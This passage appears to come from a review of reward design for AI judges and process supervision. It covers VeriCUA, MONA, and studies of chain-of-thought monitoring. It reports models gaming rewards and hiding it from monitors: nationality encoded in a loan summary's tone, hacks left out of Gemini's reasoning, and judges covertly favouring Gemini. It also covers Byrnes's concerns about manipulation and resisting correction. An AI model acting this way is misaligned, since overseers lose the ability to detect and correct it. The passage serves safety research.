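If the Judge and the Probe learned at the same time, better verdicts might come from better checks or from greater skill at operating the computer. When two Judges use the same frozen Probe, their verdicts differ because of the checks they write, how they read the evidence and when they stop. Freezing the Probe also makes it replaceable. Wang and colleagues replaced a 35-billion-parameter Probe with 9- and 4-billion-parameter ones without retraining the Judge, and agreement with the correct outcomes stayed between 82.0% and 82.7%.

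This reasoning applies to comparisons between Judges, but when a single verdict is wrong, the Probe may still be at fault, for example because it overlooked a setting that the check described correctly. The division between Judge and Probe also doesn't match the one between reasoning and exploration, because the Probe interprets what it finds when it marks a check as satisfied or violated. The Judge is instructed to accept that mark unless a screenshot clearly contradicts it.

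### One attempt per end state

GRPO compares attempts within a group, which works for the Actor because the environment can reset the task. The Judge starts from whatever state the Actor left, and repeating the Actor's actions may not recreate it. Two states with identical screenshots can differ in unsaved edits, and the Probe's clicks change the state further. Wang and colleagues therefore allow only one grading attempt per end state during training.

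They use REINFORCE++ instead of GRPO. REINFORCE++ compares each reward with the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a whole batch of attempts on different end states. The drawback is that a correct verdict earns as much credit on an obvious case as on a hard one. GRPO would give the obvious case no credit if every attempt at it succeeded.

Without a second attempt at the same state, nothing shows whether the Probe was needed. The reward therefore depends on whether the Judge used it. The last column gives the advantages for a batch with one attempt of each kind:

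| Verdict | Probe used? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | +1.0 | +1.36 |
| Right | Yes | +0.7 | +0.97 |
| Wrong | No | −0.7 | −0.82 |
| Wrong | Yes | −0.3 | −0.31 |
| Unresolved or invalid | Either | −1.0 | −1.20 |

These numbers imply a price for looking. Let $p$ be the chance of a right verdict without the Probe and $q$ the chance with it. Leaving unresolved verdicts aside, the expected reward is $1.7p-0.7$ without the Probe and $q-0.3$ with it, so using the Probe pays when

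$$q > 1.7p - 0.4.$$

If the Judge is right 70% of the time without the Probe, using the Probe raises its expected reward only if its accuracy rises above 79%. If the Judge is already right more than about 82% of the time, using the Probe lowers its expected reward even if it guarantees a right verdict. A Judge that is right half the time gains from using the Probe even if it learns nothing, because wrong verdicts are penalized less when the Probe is used. A developer for whom wrong verdicts are especially harmful would need a smaller penalty for using the Probe. The penalty is the same for one round as for two, so the reward does little to discourage an unnecessary second round.

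### Does the training work?

Wang and colleagues first trained the Judge to imitate about 1,270 grading attempts by Kimi-K2.6 that had ended in right verdicts. They then used reinforcement learning on 280 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The test compared the Judge's verdicts with those of programs that check each task's outcome, on other OSWorld trajectories and on two benchmarks that were new to the Judge:

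| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| The same model, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
| 1-billion-parameter model, prompted | 52.29% | 58.75% | 40.50% | 50.51% |
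| The same model, trained | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |

Giving GPT-5.4 two examples of good checks raised its average to 68.72%. The trained 4-billion-parameter Judge was still 5.36 points ahead, and its Probe used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer tokens, depending on the benchmark. These figures don't count the Judge's own tokens.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategy for gathering evidence matters more than the size of the model. The averages for prompted judges support this, since they all fall between 68% and 70%, from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 beat the prompted small model by 8 points on desktop tasks, and their averages are close only because it did poorly on phone tasks. On OSWorld, the trained Judge and GPT-5.4 were practically tied.

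The better evidence for training is that the same small model, with the same Probe, improved on all three benchmarks. The gain on web tasks was only 1.25 points, or five verdicts out of 400. On OSWorld, imitation raised agreement to 79.41%, about two thirds of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added the rest. The test included only trajectories that had the same outcome and nearly identical final screenshots in six reruns, so it left out the unstable end states that made single-attempt training necessary.

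The trained Judge's agreement on OSWorld was 82.00% when it could use the Probe twice and 74.09% with the Probe disabled. This gap may overstate the value of the evidence, because an "uncertain" verdict counts as wrong and a Judge without a Probe could have guessed instead. An analysis of 33 cases where the record lacked the decisive evidence suggests that the checks themselves had improved. With the trained Judge, 61.9% of the Probe's actions went towards relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% to 5.5%.

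The researchers also used the verdicts as rewards to train an Actor with GRPO. The table shows the share of tasks that the Actor solved at least once in four attempts:

| Source of the reward | All 280 tasks | 74 multi-application tasks not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.93% | 17.57% |
| Prompted 4-billion-parameter Judge | 45.71% | 20.27% |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter Judge | 47.14% | 22.97% |

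The gains of 3.21 and 5.40 points over the untrained Actor amount to nine and four tasks. The trained Judge leads the prompted one by four tasks overall, too few to be confident about. During this training, the trained Judge wrongly failed fewer successful attempts than the prompted one (4.6% against 10.0%), but it called the Probe for only 4.28% of its verdicts. Much of its advantage as a source of rewards may therefore have come from using the existing record better.

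### What does the single reward still merge?

VeriCUA gives every token the Judge writes in an attempt the same advantage, so one number trains both the choice of checks and the decision to stop. If a verdict is wrong after the Probe has run, the reward is −0.3 whether the Judge asked for the wrong thing, the Probe failed to find what the Judge asked for, or one of them misread what the Probe found. The reward term for using the Probe gives some information about whether it was worth looking, but none about whether the Judge looked for the right thing.

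A Judge can also reach the right verdict despite making mistakes. One violated check is enough for a verdict of "failure", so a Judge that wrongly marks a check as violated still earns full reward if the Actor failed for some other reason. The proof grader that invented flaws had the same weakness. Developers could reward each check separately, much as the methods for search agents reward queries that find evidence, but they would need to know which evidence settles each case.

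### Good execution and a failed goal

An agent's work can also deserve different scores for execution and for achieving the goal. The Universal Verifier, a judge that Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, reports the two separately. It reads recorded screenshots and doesn't operate the website itself. The execution score is the points earned on a list of criteria divided by the points available, leaving out criteria that turned out not to apply. The goal score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise.

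The two scores differ most clearly when something outside the agent's control blocks a well-executed task. If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from adding the product to the cart, it can earn full marks for execution but a goal score of 0. To earn full execution marks, it must report the obstacle clearly, and it loses points for giving up after one failed attempt. If it gets around the obstacle and delivers what the user wanted, it succeeds on both scores.

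In the refund task, the ledger might be offline. An agent that tries to open it and reports that it can't confirm the payment has done its job well, but the customer still has no answer. A reward for right verdicts would give this agent 0 and give 1 to an agent that correctly guessed "not paid". Separate scores let a developer credit the honest report without counting the complaint as settled.

The Universal Verifier also penalizes an agent only once for each mistake, which shows how many separate errors the agent made. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. AgentProcessBench instead marks later steps as wrong if they depend on an earlier mistake, which shows how far an error spread.

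Rosset and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For goal achievement, this depends on whether the people had seen the judge's verdicts. Before annotators saw the verdicts and the reasons for them, the judge's kappa with human labels on 106 web tasks was 0.39, below the 0.57 between the annotators themselves. Afterward, it rose to 0.63. Nearly all the changed labels went from success to failure, often because the judge had pointed out a real error, but its opinion may also have swayed some annotators.

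For execution, the judge's agreement with annotators who had not yet seen its scores was a kappa of 0.43, close to the 0.45 between annotators. Annotators therefore agreed less on whether an agent had worked well than on whether it had reached the goal. The judge's main strength is that it rarely accepts a failed task, with false-positive rates of 1% and 8% on two sets of trajectories, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones. Rosset and colleagues tested the scores against human labels but did not use the scores to train an agent.

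### When is a fixed check enough?

Sometimes a developer knows in advance exactly where the evidence will be. A short program could then search the payment ledger for a refund that was not later reversed, and no model would have to decide what to open. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. The programs read saved files, databases and the applications' internal state.

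The fixed checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and a model judge matched them on 95. The model judge tended to miss errors that are barely visible on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. It could request more of the recorded screenshots but couldn't open the files. The comparison therefore shows the value of reading the application's state directly, but not that fixed checks beat a judge like VeriCUA's, which can inspect the live application.

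The checks also needed repair before they worked this well. Wei and colleagues had an agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' results with a model's assessment. They traced 76 disagreements to faulty checks, and an automated procedure repaired 68 of them. The repairs raised the checks' agreement with people on the 120 tasks from 85.2% to 94.1%. A model judge can therefore help find mistakes in a fixed check even if it is less accurate overall.

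Fixed checks work well when a program can determine success from files or application state, and when the task recurs often enough to justify writing and testing the checks. They work less well when success depends on appearance, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because programs couldn't fully check them, so their comparison covers only tasks that suit fixed checks. Programs of this kind also supplied the correct verdicts for training and testing VeriCUA, so its accuracy on tasks without such a program hasn't been measured.

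## Does rewarding written reasoning make it less honest?

Rewarding written reasoning can make it less honest. If a model loses reward for admitting to a behaviour in its reasoning, training may remove the admission and leave the behaviour in place. Google saw this happen by accident in 2026. But the first people to argue for process supervision on safety grounds expected it to make AI systems easier to trust. The conflict arises partly because "step" can mean a line of a submitted solution, an action such as opening a ledger, or a thought a model writes before it answers.

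### The original safety case

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of the research organisation Ought gave two reasons to supervise steps. One is that many important tasks have no outcome to learn from. For example, nobody can grade a 30-year forecast in time to train on it, but people can judge whether its method is sound.

The other reason is that a system can game its measure of success. Such a measure usually records whether things seem good, and making them seem good is easier than making them good. As systems become more capable, training on the measure will favour anything that raises it, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Suppose a shop can't verify its payments and rewards its refund agent for closing complaints. The agent could get more reward by wearing customers down until they give up. If the shop instead rewards steps that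 its staff endorse in advance, the agent gets no reward for this tactic unless somebody endorses it.

In Ought's example of an AI business adviser, outcome supervision favours decisions that look good once the returns are known, while process supervision favours decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor who has examined them carefully.

Under the proposal, developers should go beyond scoring steps by dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and training each part with human examples or feedback specific to it. To answer questions, for instance, one model could write search queries, another extract passages and another summarise them. If developers then train all three together for highly rated answers, the parts may drift towards whatever raises the overall score, so that people can no longer interpret them separately. Ought conceded that training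 the whole system together would almost always do better on any single metric, and expected strong pressure to do it.

A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers is very different from this design. Scoring its sentences doesn't turn them into parts with separate roles, so the safety case doesn't automatically extend to rewards on written reasoning.

### Would it stay safe, and could it compete?

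Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined a different version of the idea in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), one that comes from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. In this version, the AI may think for hours without anyone watching, as long as it can't act on the outside world in the meantime, and then it prints a proposed step. People audit a random sample of these proposals. The reward depends on how good a step looks before anyone carries it out, and real-world results never affect it.

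Byrnes agreed that this removes one danger. An agent that happens to gain money or influence through its actions gets no reward for having done so, and training therefore doesn't make such actions more likely. But Byrnes saw two ways in which the steps could still become unsafe:

- **Persuasion.** The agent earns reward by making its next step look good to an auditor. Its explanations may become more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false where the auditor can't check them. Byrnes considered this much less serious than a reward for escaping human control.
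- **Goals that reach past the next audit.** Auditors care about what a step will lead to, so an agent that predicts their ratings well must also predict consequences. It may come to want some of those consequences for their own sake. During training this wish would help it pass audits, so the reward would reinforce it. In a new situation the wish and the audit could conflict, and a competent agent might succeed on its first attempt, before any correction.

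The second worry depends on what future systems look like. Byrnes assumed they would use a kind of reinforcement learning with an explicit model of the world and learned values, and accepted that readers who expect different systems could reach other conclusions.

Byrnes's doubts about competitiveness apply directly to investigations. An AI designing an aircraft might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. To steer the agent towards it, the auditor must not only find it reasonable but also pick it out from perhaps a million similar questions that would lead nowhere. Byrnes expected such an AI to be especially bad at actions that are valuable for the information they bring. The refund agent would have the same trouble if its auditor didn't know that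 the payment ledger can contradict the order page.

Byrnes thought the downside would probably be very large for transformative AI, but that there might be no downside, or even a benefit, for the systems of the time. The gains from step rewards in mathematics and data analysis don't settle the question, because most of those methods also passed later results back to earlier steps.

### Approval in place of later results

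Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus everything that comes later. MONA trains it on its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval $r^A$, which is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task:

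$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}[\,r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T\,], \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where at least two steps work together to earn an undeserved reward that neither would earn alone. Suppose the refund agent first writes the checklist for grading its verdict and then gives the verdict:

| Checklist the agent writes | Approval of the checklist | Later reward for passing it | Ordinary total | MONA, first step |
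|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consulted at least one record" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| "Checked whether the bank rejected the transfer" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy checklist because it makes the next step easier. MONA favours the demanding one, using the same scores. The overseer only has to rate the demanding checklist higher, and can do so without noticing that the easy one is a trick.

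One relevant experiment used loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model could therefore earn more reward by using nationality, if it could get that information past the monitor.

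With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality to the second step through its writing. The penalties stayed close to zero, while the decisions became more accurate than they could have been without nationality. In one case the model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubts, and the second step followed that tone. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality.

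In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and rewarded the model *for* mentioning nationality. It still encoded nationality in the tone, which suggests that the penalty was not why it hid nationality. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention it. The model learned to encode nationality because ordinary training passed the reward for the final decision back to the text.

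The source of the approval also matters. When the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the result a frozen model got by finishing the task, the hidden code returned, because the frozen model's decisions also responded to the tone. This is a problem for many process reward models, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from sampled continuations. The process version of GRPO doesn't fit MONA either, because it penalises a sound search when a misreading follows it.

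MONA can therefore reward a good search even if the agent can't yet use what it finds, but only if the overseer recognises the search as good. The researchers accept that, almost by definition, their agents will earn less measured reward than ordinary ones. Like Byrnes, they give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. In the loan task it was better to lose the extra reward, but in other tasks that reward could come from a good idea that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only a single step, such as flattering the overseer.

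### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Developers often use a second model to check an AI's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warned against training the AI with a penalty for such plans. They found that a model trained this way can learn to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and go on cheating.

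Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an unplanned case at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached a model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
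| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 of every 100 hacks at the start to about 46 of 126 at the end. Anyone who tracked hacking by looking for words associated with it would still have concluded that the penalty was working. The reasoning mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks at the end, so it was still useful to a monitor, though much less than before.

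This was one small run that didn't feed into any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause.

OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, and found less damage. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, Carroll, Korbak and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the affected models. They couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and they expect enough pressure of this kind to do damage eventually. Redwood Research broadly agreed in an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026). The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of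 the incident would otherwise have caused.

The two companies' results are compatible if the harm depends on how strong the pressure is and how much control a model has over its written reasoning. Korbak, Carroll and colleagues (2026) measured this control at OpenAI and found it limited, which they judged reassuring for now but no guarantee against direct pressure. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's, which might help explain why Google saw a larger effect. Nobody has tested that explanation by applying the same penalty to both companies' models.

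### Is the reasoning safe if only the verdict earns reward?

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids the problem Google ran into, but it doesn't ensure that a monitor can learn anything from the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with rewards that depended only on the output. For each task, they trained one model on a correct reward and another on a flawed reward that favoured something the task didn't require.

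One of the tasks was judging. The model read two responses to the same instruction, one written by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model, and divided one point between them. The researchers chose pairs that people had liked equally, so the right division was 0.5 and 0.5. The flawed reward was highest for giving 0.9 to Gemini and 0.1 to Claude. If $o$ is the model's pair of scores and $o^*$ the pair that the reward favours, then

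$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert o - o^*\rVert_1.$$

Here the double bars mean the sum of the two absolute differences. Under the flawed reward, a fair division scores $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4+0.4) = 0.6$ and the biased one scores 1.

The three models trained this way favoured Gemini in 93% to 100% of cases, but their reasoning rarely mentioned who had written what. A monitor that read the reasoning almost never detected the bias, scoring between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale where a perfect monitor scores 1. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one didn't help, because the reasoning contained so little evidence of the bias. In the other two tasks, models learned to exceed a word limit or to write code that failed some of its tests. Across all three tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks.

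Nothing penalised these models for being open about the bias. If all the rollouts in a group discuss response quality but only some favour Gemini, the discussion doesn't distinguish the high scores from the low ones. Training can then shift the scores without changing the reasoning. In some coding runs, though, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code", which gave the monitor even less information.

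The conflict between the instructions and the reward wasn't the only cause. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions, so that a long answer no longer broke them, two of the three models became harder to monitor and one became easier. That model tended to list many topics to cover, and the monitor could predict a long answer from the list.

They also found a partial remedy that doesn't require grading the reasoning. After the first training run, another model compares high-reward and low-reward outputs and describes what the reward seems to favour. The developers then train the original model again, adding this description to the prompt for half of the rollouts but removing it when the model learns from them. With this change, the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks, up from 18%. The models still hacked in 79% of cases, compared with 87% before, so the remedy mainly makes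 the hacking easier to detect. It also led the monitor to wrongly flag some models that had learned to score fairly on the judging task.

The evidence from training on verdicts alone is therefore mixed. In Google's comparison run, mentions of hacking held steady once the pressure on the reasoning was gone. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the reasoning revealed little of the models' bias even without such pressure. Their rewards were deliberately wrong, and a correct reward would have left no bias to conceal. Reasoning can still be poor under a correct reward. An older model trained with TIPS got worse at checking steps while its verdicts improved. Models may also write down less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers see this in OpenAI's Astra.

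### Three targets for a reward

Much of this evidence fits together once we ask what a reward is checking and what a model would have to change to earn it:

| Target of the reward | What a checker can compare it with | How a model could earn it without deserving it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of a solution's steps | The mathematics, the data or a run of the code | Write an error that the grader overlooks |
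| Actions that leave a record | A log kept by the environment | Open the right record and ignore it |
| Private reasoning | Often only the text itself | Leave out whatever costs reward |

The results from mathematics mainly concern whether a solution's steps are valid. The line 7 × 8 = 54 is wrong whatever the model was thinking, and the only honest way to improve the score is to correct it. Uesato and colleagues found fewer faulty steps in solutions with correct answers when training or selection favoured sound steps, and Shao and colleagues' grader learned to report real flaws more often. Neither result shows that the model used the written steps to reach its answer, because it could guess the answer and then write a valid derivation.

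The experiments on search agents concern recorded actions. An agent can't earn credit for retrieving a passage without retrieving it, so this reward is harder to satisfy with words alone. The original safety argument is also strongest here, because an overseer can approve a proposed search before it happens and check the log afterwards to see whether it did. Byrnes's objection still applies, since the overseer may not recognise a valuable search. The loan experiment shows that the protection weakens when the recorded action is itself a piece of writing. The monitor could check that the summary didn't mention nationality, but it missed what the tone conveyed.

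The warnings from Baker and colleagues and from Google are about private reasoning, so they don't show that scoring the lines of a proof or crediting a useful search makes a model deceptive.

A model's private reasoning about a mathematics problem may also be its solution, so the effect of rewarding that text depends on what it is rewarded for. Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning can become obscure when the reward for it conflicts with the reward for the output. A sound derivation and a right answer usually go together, so rewarding both creates little conflict. In Google's run, a shortcut could earn reward through the output but lose it through the reasoning, and the model could avoid that loss by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

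### Checking a judge by what it opened

A judge that investigates leaves all three kinds of trace. Suppose it reviews the refund agent's work and reports, "I checked the ledger, and the refund went out." The shop can check its own log to see whether the judge opened the ledger. If it did, a person or another model can open the same ledger and find the reversal of 5 March. Neither check requires trusting the judge's account of its thinking. The log would also show if a judge had answered without looking, as Search-R1's agent did when it relied on memory.

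The log has to come from the shop's systems, because a log written by the judge could be inaccurate too. Even a reliable log won't reveal every fault. A judge may open every relevant record and still favour agents from one developer, like the judges that learned to prefer Gemini, and its stated reasons probably wouldn't reveal this. To test for such a bias, the shop can use the method from the loan experiment and give the judge the same 100 cases twice, changing only the name of the agent's developer. Judges vary somewhat from run to run, so the shop also repeats the 100 cases with no change. If 4 verdicts differ in the plain repeat and 20 differ when the name changes, the name is affecting the verdicts, even if the judge gives other reasons.

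The shop can test the decision to stop in a similar way. If the judge stops after the order page and writes that the evidence was sufficient, the log confirms only that it stopped. The shop can add the ledger to the judge's record at that point and let the judge continue. If the verdict changes, the evidence was not sufficient, but the change doesn't show why the judge concluded that it was, or whether it had concluded that.

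For training, this suggests rewarding the judge for right verdicts and for opening the records that settle a case, while leaving its private reasoning ungraded. The reward for opening records has to come with a right verdict, or the judge could learn to open the ledger without using it. Carroll and colleagues say that OpenAI still aims to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and Google gave its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes there. Developers can then keep using the reasoning for leads. They should take it seriously if the judge writes that it is guessing, but the absence of such a remark doesn't prove that it checked.
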